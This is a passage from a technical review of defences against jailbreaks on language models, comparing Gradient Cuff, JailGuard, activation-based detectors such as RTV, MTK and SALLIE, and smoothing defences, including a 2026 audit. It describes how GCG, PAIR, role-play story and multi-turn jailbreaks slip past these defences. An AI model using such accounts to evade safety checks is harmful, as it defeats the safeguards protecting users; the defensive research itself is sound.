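Here Yᵢ is 1 if reply i is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, so the refusal loss is the share of replies that are not refusals. The name is slightly confusing because a low refusal loss means the model mostly refuses. If it refuses seven times out of ten, the refusal loss is 0.3.

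In its first step, Gradient Cuff rejects any prompt with a refusal loss below 0.5. This stops most plain harmful requests, along with jailbreaks that work less than half the time.

Step two looks for jailbreaks that usually work. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient Cuff adds the same small random vector to every token's embedding, samples another N replies and computes the refusal loss again. It does this P times with different random vectors, then estimates the gradient, which describes how fast the refusal loss changes around the prompt:

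g(x) = (1/P) × Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] × uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random vector, and μ sets the size of the change. If the length of g(x), known as its norm, exceeds a threshold, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt. The threshold comes from a set of harmless prompts. For a 5% target, the operator sets it so that the two steps together reject at most 5% of them. (Hu, Chen and Ho print the formula without dividing by P, but the norms they report fit the version with the division.)

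### Why a jailbreak should have a steep gradient

A model normally refuses a harmful request, and a jailbreak uses particular wording to get past that refusal. If the wording barely works, almost any small change to it should bring the refusal back, and the refusal loss will drop sharply. A model has no reason to refuse a harmless question, so the refusal loss should stay near 1 however the question is changed. A plain harmful request may also have a small gradient, because the model refuses it both before and after the change, so step one is necessary.

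Hu, Chen and Ho used N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02. With these settings, the norm for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 or Vicuna can't be much above 1,013, and it reaches that value only if every random change flips all ten replies between answering and refusing. The median GCG prompt on Llama-2 had a norm of 1,013, so every change flipped every reply for at least half of these prompts.

The thresholds were much lower, at 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna. On this scale, a prompt would reach the threshold if each random change shifted the refusal rate by about 42 percentage points on Llama-2 or 13 on Vicuna.

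A shift of 13 points can arise by chance when the detector samples only ten replies. Suppose Vicuna refuses a borderline request 40% of the time, with or without the random changes. Then the true gradient is zero, but the estimated refusal rate will vary between sets of ten replies. This variation alone would typically produce a norm of about 200, well above Vicuna's threshold.

### The cost of 110 replies

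Gradient Cuff needs N replies to the original prompt and another N for each of the P random changes, which makes N(P + 1) in total, or 110 with the default settings. A prompt that fails step one needs only ten. Harmless prompts nearly always pass step one, so ordinary users' requests usually need all 110.

Generating the replies in parallel reduces the delay. On Vicuna, the average time per prompt rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, and peak memory rose from 26 to 42 GB. For operators with less compute, trying more random changes is better than sampling more replies to each. When Hu, Chen and Ho raised the total number of replies from 10 to 40, detection improved by 13.7 percentage points with more changes, but by only 2.6 points with more replies per change.

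Some newer detectors avoid sampling replies. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a model grade a prompt from 0 to 9, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign, and combines the two scores. It computes each score from the probabilities the model assigns to the digits, without using the generated answer. This takes far less computation than sampling replies, but it measures how harmful the prompt seems rather than whether the model's refusal is fragile.

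### Results at a 5% target

Hu, Chen and Ho used six attacks on 100 harmful requests. TAP and PAIR both write readable jailbreaks. AutoDAN here is the genetic algorithm, not the suffix generator of the same name. The translated prompts were in German, French, Swedish and Chinese. The figures are the shares of prompts that Gradient Cuff or the model itself refused.

| Prompts | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
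| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 100% |
| Translations | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Step two contributes a lot, especially on Vicuna. Without it, the average refusal rate for attacks was 69.8% on Llama-2 and 29.6% on Vicuna. With SmoothLLM, using 110 copies and 20% of characters swapped, the rates were 76.3% on Llama-2 and 41.3% on Vicuna.

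These figures are high partly because they include attacks that would have failed anyway. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attacks succeeded against an undefended Llama-2 only 16.2% of the time. Gradient Cuff reduced that to 2.8% and SmoothLLM to 1.9%, so SmoothLLM did slightly better on this measure. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff was clearly better. It reduced the success rate from 46.4% to 13.0%, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 23.5%.

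The false positive rates are low, but they were measured on only 100 harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, these rates would produce about 25 false alarms for each attack caught on Llama-2 and about 46 on Vicuna.

### Harmless prompts with unstable answers

The two detectors make different assumptions about harmless prompts, so they raise false alarms on different ones.

| | JailGuard | Gradient Cuff |
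|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The text or image | The token embeddings |
| What it measures | Differences between replies | Changes in how often the model refuses |
| Access needed | Sending prompts and reading replies | The model's embedding layer |
| Replies per prompt | 8 | 10 or 110 |
| What it expects of a harmless prompt | Similar replies every time | Hardly any refusals |

JailGuard has trouble with creative requests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user asking for group chat names. The model may suggest completely different names each time, even if the prompt stays the same. An ambiguous question such as "What is Mercury?" could cause the same problem, since one reply may describe the planet and another the metal. JailGuard could allow for this if it also sampled several replies to the unaltered prompt and measured how much they differ.

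A factual question can trigger a false alarm if the model words one answer unusually. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model gave the same simple sentence in over 70% of its replies. But with enough copies of the prompt, one reply gave the same answer in very different words, which produced a divergence of 0.11. Since one odd reply is enough to flag a prompt, extra copies catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. On a sample of 1,000 text prompts, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%, while overall accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies.

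None of this affects Gradient Cuff, which counts ten different lists of names as ten non-refusals. It has difficulty with harmless requests that the model sometimes refuses, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work. The test prompts probably included few of these, because Hu, Chen and Ho removed conversations that the source had labelled toxic.

Borderline harmful requests are hard for both detectors. One attack that JailGuard missed was a request for help with a story in which a character takes valuables across a border unnoticed. The model treated it as an ordinary request, so there was little disagreement between responses to detect.

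Other borderline requests may flip from refusal to compliance. Pratap and colleagues found that attacks on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, succeeded 38 times out of 100 with SmoothLLM and only 24 times without it. They suggest that the random edits caused some of these flips. The difference could be chance, but if they are right, a detector that measures disagreement could treat the flips as a warning, whereas a vote lets more attacks succeed.

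*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an autonomous AI research project that started from the same idea as JailGuard. The project measured disagreement with semantic entropy, which groups replies by meaning and is high when they are spread over many groups. It later stopped testing this as a detector and investigated a "consistency confound" instead. Consistent replies are a problem for any method that relies on disagreement, because a model that complies with an adversarial prompt every time produces no more disagreement than one answering a harmless question.

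### Later comparisons

Developers of competing detectors have since tested both methods and mostly got worse results. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) ran JailGuard with its original thresholds on new data.

| Kind of attack | Missed by JailGuard |
|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks | 12% |
| Text injections | 80% |
| Image jailbreaks | 61% |
| Image injections | 44% |

JailGuard flagged 8% of harmless text prompts and 13% of harmless images. The result for text jailbreaks is good, but the others are far below what JailGuard's developers reported. This may be partly because Azov and colleagues retuned the thresholds for several other detectors but not for JailGuard, although its developers recommend retuning them for each system. JailGuard's median time per input was about 12.9 seconds, much longer than the one to two seconds its developers estimated for replies generated in parallel.

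*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared JailGuard with other image detectors and with its own method, which uses a model's activations. JailGuard's average AUROC was 0.81 on Qwen-VL but only 0.55 on LLaVA, barely better than chance. It also flagged harmless image prompts that sounded alarming, 24% of them on Qwen-VL and 45% on LLaVA.

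In a test on text with ten attacks, Gradient Cuff had an average AUROC of 0.65 on Llama-2, 0.67 on Vicuna, 0.60 on Mistral and 0.43 (worse than chance) on Llama-3. Its AUROC for GCG on Llama-2 was 0.57.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG attacks and flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. Any detector with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.855 on those prompts. The two tests used different harmless prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The scoring may also have contributed, because AUROC requires a single score and Gradient Cuff has two steps. If Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ranked prompts by gradient norm alone, an attack that the model always refused would have a gradient near zero and count as harmless, although step one would have stopped it.

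The second test also measured false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. Gradient Cuff flagged 12% of them. Adding similar prompts to the data used to set up the detector reduced this to 8%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 90% to 85%.

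## Comparing a model's internal activations with safe references

JailGuard and Gradient Cuff generate between 8 and 110 replies to check one prompt. An operator who runs the model can instead use an activation detector, which needs only a single pass through the model. The detector compares the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, before it generates any reply, with those it computes for a set of known prompts.

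### Hidden states and the refusal direction

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which feeds into the next layer. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, or about 87,000 numbers per token. A token's hidden state can depend on all the tokens before it, so most detectors use the hidden state of the last token, which can reflect the whole prompt.

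A fluent jailbreak may contain no odd wording, but it still has to get the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. If refusal depends on a pattern in the hidden states, the jailbreak has to weaken that pattern. The prompt's hidden states may then resemble neither those of a harmless question nor those of a harmful request the model would refuse.

One such pattern is the refusal direction. To find it at layer l, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the last-token hidden states in each set, and subtract:

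r_l = mean hidden state on harmful prompts − mean hidden state on harmless prompts

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) builds on work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied the refusal direction in 13 open chat models. Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless prompts, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues also found that GCG suffixes work by suppressing the direction.

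### How RTV scores a prompt

Derya and Sunar used the refusal direction to build a detector for Llama-3-8B called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which they published in May 2026. It works like this:

1. Run the model on 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones, and compute the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32.
2. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden states of the last five tokens, at each of the three layers. This gives 15 numbers between −1 and 1.
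3. Compute the mean and covariance of these numbers for the harmless prompts, and do the same for the harmful ones. The covariance records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
4. For a new prompt, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each group. Flag the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold.

If f is the new prompt's list of 15 numbers, and μ and Σ are a group's mean and covariance, the distance to that group is

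d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

and the score is

M = min(d to harmless group, d to harmful group)

With a single number, d is how many standard deviations the prompt is from the group's average. With several numbers, d also accounts for correlations, so a combination of values that rarely occur together counts as far from the average even if each value is common.

RTV lets plainly harmful requests through, because the model should refuse those itself. It flags only prompts that fit neither group.

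RTV's main attraction is that none of these steps uses examples of jailbreaks. A detector that needs only normal prompts might catch an attack that nobody has invented yet. JBShield, the earlier detector that Derya and Sunar wanted to improve on, needs 30 examples of each kind of attack.

### A two-number example

Suppose RTV recorded only the last token's alignment with the refusal direction at layers 18 and 32. Harmless prompts average 0.1 at both layers, and plainly harmful prompts average 0.5. Within each group, the values at each layer have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between the two layers is 0.8, so a prompt above its group's average at one layer is usually above it at the other.

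| Prompt | Layer 18 | Layer 32 | Distance to harmless | Distance to harmful | Score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Unusual harmless | −0.10 | −0.10 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Plainly harmful | 0.55 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Jailbreak | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The unusual harmless prompt and the jailbreak are about equally far from the harmless average in ordinary distance (0.28 and 0.32). But the harmless prompt is low at both layers, as the correlation would suggest, while the jailbreak is slightly high at one layer and very high at the other.

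If the two numbers follow a bell curve, 95% of a group lies within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45, so a threshold there would flag only the jailbreak. With 15 numbers, the corresponding distance is 5.0. Derya and Sunar used a threshold of 4.71.

In their charts, harmless prompts mostly have positive alignment and harmful ones mostly have negative alignment, which is the opposite of what their definition implies. They probably subtracted the averages in the other order. This wouldn't affect the detector, because reversing every sign leaves the distances unchanged.

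### What RTV caught

Derya and Sunar mainly tested RTV on JB-GCG, a suffix attack they had designed to get past JBShield. RTV caught all 164 prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81% at a 1% rate. They also tested it on existing attacks, with 50 prompts each, and some of the results follow.

| Attack | Caught by RTV | Caught by JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| JB-GCG | 100% | about 0% |
| SAA (a hand-written template plus a searched suffix) | 100% | 100% |
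| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 100% | 97% |
| Translation into Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Base64 | 100% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the web | 96% | 91% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | 58% | 77% |

RTV did worst on PAIR and AutoDAN, which both produce readable prompts. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's prompts produce hidden states close to those of harmless prompts. So fluent jailbreaks from these attacks don't always look unusual inside the model.

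The perfect score on JB-GCG somewhat overstates how well RTV works. RTV needs no jailbreaks for its calibration, but Derya and Sunar got the idea for it by studying how JB-GCG prompts differ from normal ones, and then tested it on prompts from the same attack. The 88% on ordinary GCG is probably a better guide to how it would do on a new suffix attack. The table doesn't include attacks that targeted RTV itself, and a few of those got through.

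RTV's 5% false positive rate is an average over harmless and plainly harmful prompts. It flagged 7 of the 100 harmless test prompts and 3 of the 100 plainly harmful ones. Only the 7% rate applies to ordinary users, who mostly send harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the rest were harmless, RTV would raise about 70 false alarms for each attack, even if it caught every attack.

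Derya and Sunar's main text puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, but an appendix describes setting it using the test prompts. The appendix is probably correct for the experiments it reports, because the combined rate there is exactly 5% for all five calibration sizes. If so, the threshold was chosen to produce the 5% rate, and the rate on new prompts could be higher.

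In tests on one model, RTV needed few calibration prompts. With 20 per group it still caught every JB-GCG prompt, but with 10 it caught only 79%, because ten examples are too few to estimate how 15 numbers vary together. Layer 18 alone was nearly enough, catching 98%.

### Following a prompt through the layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, uses every layer and doesn't need a refusal direction. Its reference set has 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones, again with no jailbreaks.

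At each layer, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their last-token hidden states are to the new prompt's. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless references in the sorted list. The average is 5.5, the lowest possible, if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 305.5 if 300 harmful references come first, followed by ten harmless ones. Using positions instead of distances makes the layers comparable, because a distance that is large at one layer may be small at another.

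Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each prompt has 32 averages. Harmless prompts should have low averages at every layer. In tests by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, jailbreaks often had harmful neighbours in the middle layers and moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. The researchers interpret this move as the model shifting from refusal to compliance.

MTK then fits an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, only to the lists from harmless prompts. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any example that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest.

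Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna with ten attacks. The average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model. On PAIR, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98. That looks much better than RTV's result, but RTV's result is a detection rate, which isn't directly comparable with an AUROC.

They also compared how many GCG attacks MTK and HiddenDetect caught at different false positive rates. HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt aligns with a vector built from refusal words such as "sorry".

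| False positive rate | Caught by MTK | Caught by HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 88% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |

If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack, MTK at the 5% setting would raise about 54 false alarms for each attack it caught. At the 0.1% setting, it would raise about five for each attack caught, but it would miss four in five attacks.

Some details of the test probably favour MTK. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that the reference and test prompts come from different datasets, but they built the jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, and 100 of the harmful references are also from AdvBench. Average AUROC on three attacks rose from 0.838 with 200 references per group to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600, although they describe this last change as a marginal gain. They may have picked 800 because it did best on these attacks.

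Tehabsim and colleagues found another problem in the data released with MTK. The SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so a detector could score well just by recognising that request. They built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

### Learning from known jailbreaks

Other activation detectors do train on jailbreaks. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, studied eight open models. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional block and approximated it as the sum of 20 simple patterns:

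X(n, t, j) ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(n) × bᵣ(t) × cᵣ(j), for r from 1 to 20

Here n is the prompt, t is the position in the text, and j is the position in the hidden state. The 20 values of aᵣ(n) summarise prompt n, and a small classifier learns from labelled examples which values indicate jailbreaks.

Kadali and Papalexakis report consistently high F1 scores, often from the early layers onwards, but do not give a false positive rate for detection. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and none were GCG or PAIR prompts.

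Three of the eight models were base models, which have had no training to refuse. The classifier separated the prompts in these models too, so it can't be relying on signs that refusal is failing. It more likely detects the writing style these jailbreaks share. That could still be useful, but a text classifier might do the same without access to the model's internals.

They also tried skipping the layers where the classifier was most confident, in a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to remove its refusals. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent replies as successes, and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. These figures measure the effect of skipping layers, not the classifier's detection rate.

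SALLIE, by Azov and colleagues, covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, in images as well as text. It has by far the largest reference set of these methods, with about 45,000 benign examples and 20,000 attacks. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the 3 to 11 references nearest to the new prompt (the number depends on the settings) and computes the share that are attacks. It then averages these shares over the layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

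Azov and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model, allowing at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. These are the results on new data.

| | Gemma-3 | Phi-3.5 | SmolVLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks caught | 80% | 61% | 70% |
| Text injections caught | 75% | 68% | 24% |
| Image jailbreaks caught | 76% | 100% | 0% |
| Image injections caught | 68% | 100% | 41% |
| Benign text flagged | 6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
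| Benign images flagged | 0% | 10.7% | 0% |

If 1 prompt in 1,000 were a text jailbreak, SALLIE would raise about 2 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught on SmolVLM2, 8 on Phi-3.5 and 75 on Gemma-3. The SmolVLM2 and Phi-3.5 figures are uncertain because they are based on only 1 and 3 false alarms, respectively, on 600 benign texts. On SmolVLM2, SALLIE missed about three-quarters of the text injections.

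Averages can hide complete failures. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the injections from one image benchmark and none of the 140 from another.

For text, asking a commercial model whether the input was an attack worked better. GPT-4.1 Mini caught 93% of the text jailbreaks and 99% of the text injections, with no false alarms on the 600 benign texts. But it missed about a quarter of the image attacks, and an operator has to pay for every check. SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to process a 1,000-token text, without generating a reply.

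*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on another activation-based classifier, tested on 105,000 samples. It caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. At a stricter threshold, it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of benign prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the stricter threshold would still produce about 62 false alarms for each jailbreak caught.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

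Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the OR-Bench benchmark to test how often detectors flag harmless prompts that contain words common in harmful requests, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts on Llama-2.

| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | GCG attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
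| SelfDefend | GPT-3.5's opinion of the prompt | 4% | 55% | 99% |
| HSF | Classifier on last-layer hidden states | 5% | 32% | 38% |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 4% | 9% | 71% |
| HiddenDetect | Alignment with refusal words | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| SmoothLLM | Replies to edited copies | 6% | 4% | 95% |
| SaP | Limits of a "safe" region at one layer | 4% | 3% | 73% |
| MTK | Neighbours across all layers | 5% | 2% | 95% |

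Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that most detectors raise far more false alarms on such prompts. In their test, this was true of SelfDefend, HSF, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. But HiddenDetect's false alarm rate hardly changed, and the rates for SaP and SmoothLLM fell slightly, so using activations doesn't by itself cause the increase.

MTK's 2% false alarm rate is a good result, but a quarter of its harmless references came from OR-Bench, the source of the test prompts. The other detectors also raised fewer false alarms when their training data included similar prompts, though some then missed more attacks. SaP's detection rate, for example, dropped from 73% to 41%. MTK wasn't tested without its OR-Bench references, so it's hard to say how much of its low false alarm rate comes from the method.

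The OR-Bench prompts were also easier because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept only those that the model did not refuse. They argue that no detector based on a model's internals could recognise a prompt as harmless if the model treats it as harmful. This is somewhat reasonable, since a false alarm makes little difference to a user whose question the model would refuse anyway. But it also means that these detectors can repeat the model's mistakes about what is dangerous.

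With images, MTK flagged 1.4% of alarming but harmless prompts on LLaVA and 7.3% on Qwen-VL. HiddenDetect flagged 23.4% and 11.5%.

SALLIE's validation data included 250 prompts from XSTest, the source of the Harry Potter question. On the models that met the 0.1% limit, SALLIE raised at most 14 false alarms among about 14,300 benign texts, so it flagged at most 5.6% of the XSTest prompts. Derya and Sunar didn't test RTV on such prompts. RTV may do badly on them, because a harmless prompt that partly aligns with the refusal direction could fall in the gap between the two groups.

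### New tasks, models and languages

These detectors compare every prompt with a fixed set of references, so false alarms can rise sharply when users write prompts unlike those references. CPD Online instead takes its baseline from each developer's system prompt.

SALLIE's false positive rate on Gemma-3 depends heavily on the task. Azov and colleagues set its text threshold using almost only exam questions, with a limit of 0.1% false positives. On new text, the rate was 6%. SALLIE wrongly flagged 11% of general instructions and 7% of reading questions, but no hotel reviews.

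Careful tuning can increase false positives. On Phi-3.5, Azov and colleagues' fully tuned detector flagged 10.7% of the 460 benign images. When they used settings shared between models and tuned only the threshold, the detector flagged none of those images and still caught 97.5% of the image attacks.

MTK's performance also depends on its references. With harmful references from the SafeRLHF dataset, its AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.929 when the harmless references were Dolly instructions and 0.818 when they were UltraChat conversations. RTV's AUROC barely changed over five random draws of calibration prompts, but all five draws came from the same two datasets, so this doesn't show how RTV would handle a different kind of prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues saw false alarms rise when they moved from Dolly to real users' prompts.

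Hidden states from one model can't serve as references for another, so an operator who upgrades a model has to run all the reference prompts through the new version. Azov and colleagues tested whether the other settings carry over by applying those chosen on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 to Gemma-4. The choice of layers and number of neighbours carried over fairly well, but the thresholds did not. With the old thresholds, F1 was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. Retuning only the thresholds raised it to 0.79 and 0.98.

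None of these studies reports false positive rates for harmless prompts in other languages. RTV got a perfect score on attacks translated into Zulu, but its harmless references came from Alpaca, a set of English instructions. Compared with those references, any text in Zulu or Base64 might be an outlier, even a request for a recipe. An operator can easily check this by translating a few hundred harmless prompts into each language that users write in and counting how many the detector flags.

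## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Most of the methods described so far look for something odd in a prompt or try to break something fragile in it. A semantic jailbreak may contain neither. Pratap and colleagues reprint one example, a long story in which plane-crash survivors who are experts in various fields trade their knowledge for food and shelter. The story gives the survivors a reason to answer any question.

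### Why surface signatures disappear

A perplexity filter does not detect a jailbreak written as a story in ordinary English. The words are probable, so no ten-token window has unusually high perplexity.

Erase-and-check works when deleting the end of a prompt exposes a plain harmful request. It may fail on a jailbreak written as a story, because deleting the end leaves a shorter story with the same premise.

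SmoothLLM's typos rarely change what a story means, so the attack may still work in most of the edited copies. In that case α, the chance that a single copy is safe, is close to zero, and the vote returns roughly what the model would have said without the defense.

Rewriting a prompt is supposed to preserve its meaning, so it also tends to preserve a jailbreak that works through its meaning. Self-denoised smoothing may even rebuild the jailbreak after hiding part of it. If the defence hides 30% of the words, a model can usually restore the story from the other 70%.

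### The 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2026. They ran six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all on one workstation. Their 100 prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers, plus some they wrote themselves. They used Llama Guard 3 to label the replies, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

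Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes about an attack and what they expected to see if that assumption was false. They predicted that attacks would succeed against SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing at least as often as with no defence. They also predicted that the success rate against erase-and-check would stay the same however much text it erased, and that the perplexity filter would detect almost no attacks at any threshold.

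The audit produced 13,800 records. The table gives attack success rates for single-message attacks, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
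| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no defence protects consistently against these attacks and that defences sometimes make models less safe.

The perplexity result is the clearest, with no detections in 3,000 records. Those records come from only 100 prompts, each tested at five thresholds for six models, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate tests. Still, a detector that caught just 5% of such prompts would miss 100 in a row less than 1% of the time.

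Erase-and-check had the same 13.16% success rate whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In 84% of the records, every shortened version counted as safe. The main problem therefore seems to be that the guard model didn't recognise these prompts as harmful at any length.

In the other 283 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet the audit lists 91 of these records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under the published rule, one flagged version is enough to block a prompt. If "unsafe" is the guard model's verdict, erase-and-check should have blocked all 283, and the success rate would have been about 8%.

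### Did the defences make models less safe?

Four models refused every prompt without a defence, so their baseline attack success rate was zero and the prediction of a rate "at or above baseline" had to hold. Only the results for Granite and Phi-4 can show whether a defence helps. The average attack success rate on these two models was 40% with no defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 47% with semantic smoothing and about 32% with each of the other three defences.

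Pratap and colleagues report that the rate rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Seven of those were on the four models where the rate couldn't fall. On Granite and Phi-4, the rate fell in six combinations and rose in four.

They also attribute the rises on the four resistant models entirely to the defences, which can't be right for all of them. As published, erase-and-check and the perplexity filter either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can create a jailbreak. Yet DeepSeek went from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma went from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. The most likely explanations are that the models answered differently on another run or that the judge was inconsistent.

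The crash story shows how judging could go wrong. It ends by asking the model to reply briefly if it has understood, and the audit sent the story as a complete attack in a single message. A model that answers "Understood" has agreed to go along with the story but hasn't said anything harmful, so a judge could reasonably label the reply either way.

All this makes the audit's most striking result less convincing. The attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. The p-value was about 0.03, uncorrected for the number of comparisons. If the defences had no effect and the ten comparisons on Granite and Phi-4 were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would still be about one in four.

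Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter's perplexity detector never flagged a prompt. If each rate is taken over 100 prompts, the drop has a p-value of about 0.016, so it is stronger evidence of an effect than the rise with SmoothLLM.

The filter's second rule, a "token-ratio" check, may explain part of this fall. It stopped 803 of the 3,000 records, or 27%. If it stopped successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, it would have lowered Phi-4's rate to about 18%, accounting for half of the observed fall. The same calculation gives 41% for Granite, but the measured rate was 52%. The rule may have happened to stop the prompts that worked on Phi-4, or much of the difference may be variation between runs.

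SmoothLLM's vote could also have raised the jailbreak rate, even without the typos. With ten copies, voting makes a jailbreak more likely if a single copy would succeed more than about 58% of the time. The audit could have distinguished between these explanations by running the undefended models several times and the vote on unedited copies.

Self-denoised smoothing cut the jailbreak success rate on Granite from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001), the largest change on any model that was vulnerable to begin with. Pratap and colleagues dismiss this improvement as noise, partly because the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36% with the same defence. That seems unfair, because the rise on Phi-4 was not statistically significant.

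### Why the earlier results on PAIR looked better

SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 in its developers' tests, and SemanticSmooth did better. These results seem to conflict with the audit, because PAIR's prompts are also readable English.

Some of the settings differed.

| Defence | Earlier tests | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 10 copies, 5% of characters edited | 10 copies, 10% edited |
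| SemanticSmooth | Trained network chooses the rewrites | 7 rewrites, no mention of training a network |
| Erase-and-check | Erases up to 20 tokens | Erases up to about 40, 118 or 198 tokens |
| Perplexity filter | Perplexity of the whole prompt, sometimes with its length | 10-token windows and a token-ratio check |

The difference could matter a lot for SemanticSmooth. In tests by Ji and colleagues, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna less than half as often when the network chose the rewrites as when they were chosen at random. Robey and colleagues found that some judges misread confused replies, so the extra typos could matter for SmoothLLM if they caused such replies.

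The way researchers select attacks probably matters more. PAIR keeps revising a prompt until it works on a particular model. Some of the resulting prompts may barely work and might fail on a second run. Ji and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 86% of the time on undefended Llama-2 when they reused saved prompts, but only 16% when they ran the attack afresh. The saved set therefore probably consists mostly of prompts that had already worked.

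With SemanticSmooth, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 24% on the saved prompts and from 16% to 2% in the fresh attack. Part of the fall on the saved prompts may come from running them a second time. Rerunning them without a defence would show whether it does.

Public jailbreaks are different because people share the ones that work on many models, often for months. The audit's prompts were also long, averaging about 400 tokens. A long role-play prompt can state its premise several times, so a few typos or a loose paraphrase is less likely to remove it.

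Both sets of results can therefore be right. Random edits and rewrites can stop a readable prompt that barely gets past a model's refusals, but they seem to do much less against one that gets past them easily, as many of these did on Granite.

### Splitting a request over several messages

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over a conversation so that each message looks innocent. A filter that checks one message at a time may approve every message while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this "conversational risk accumulation".

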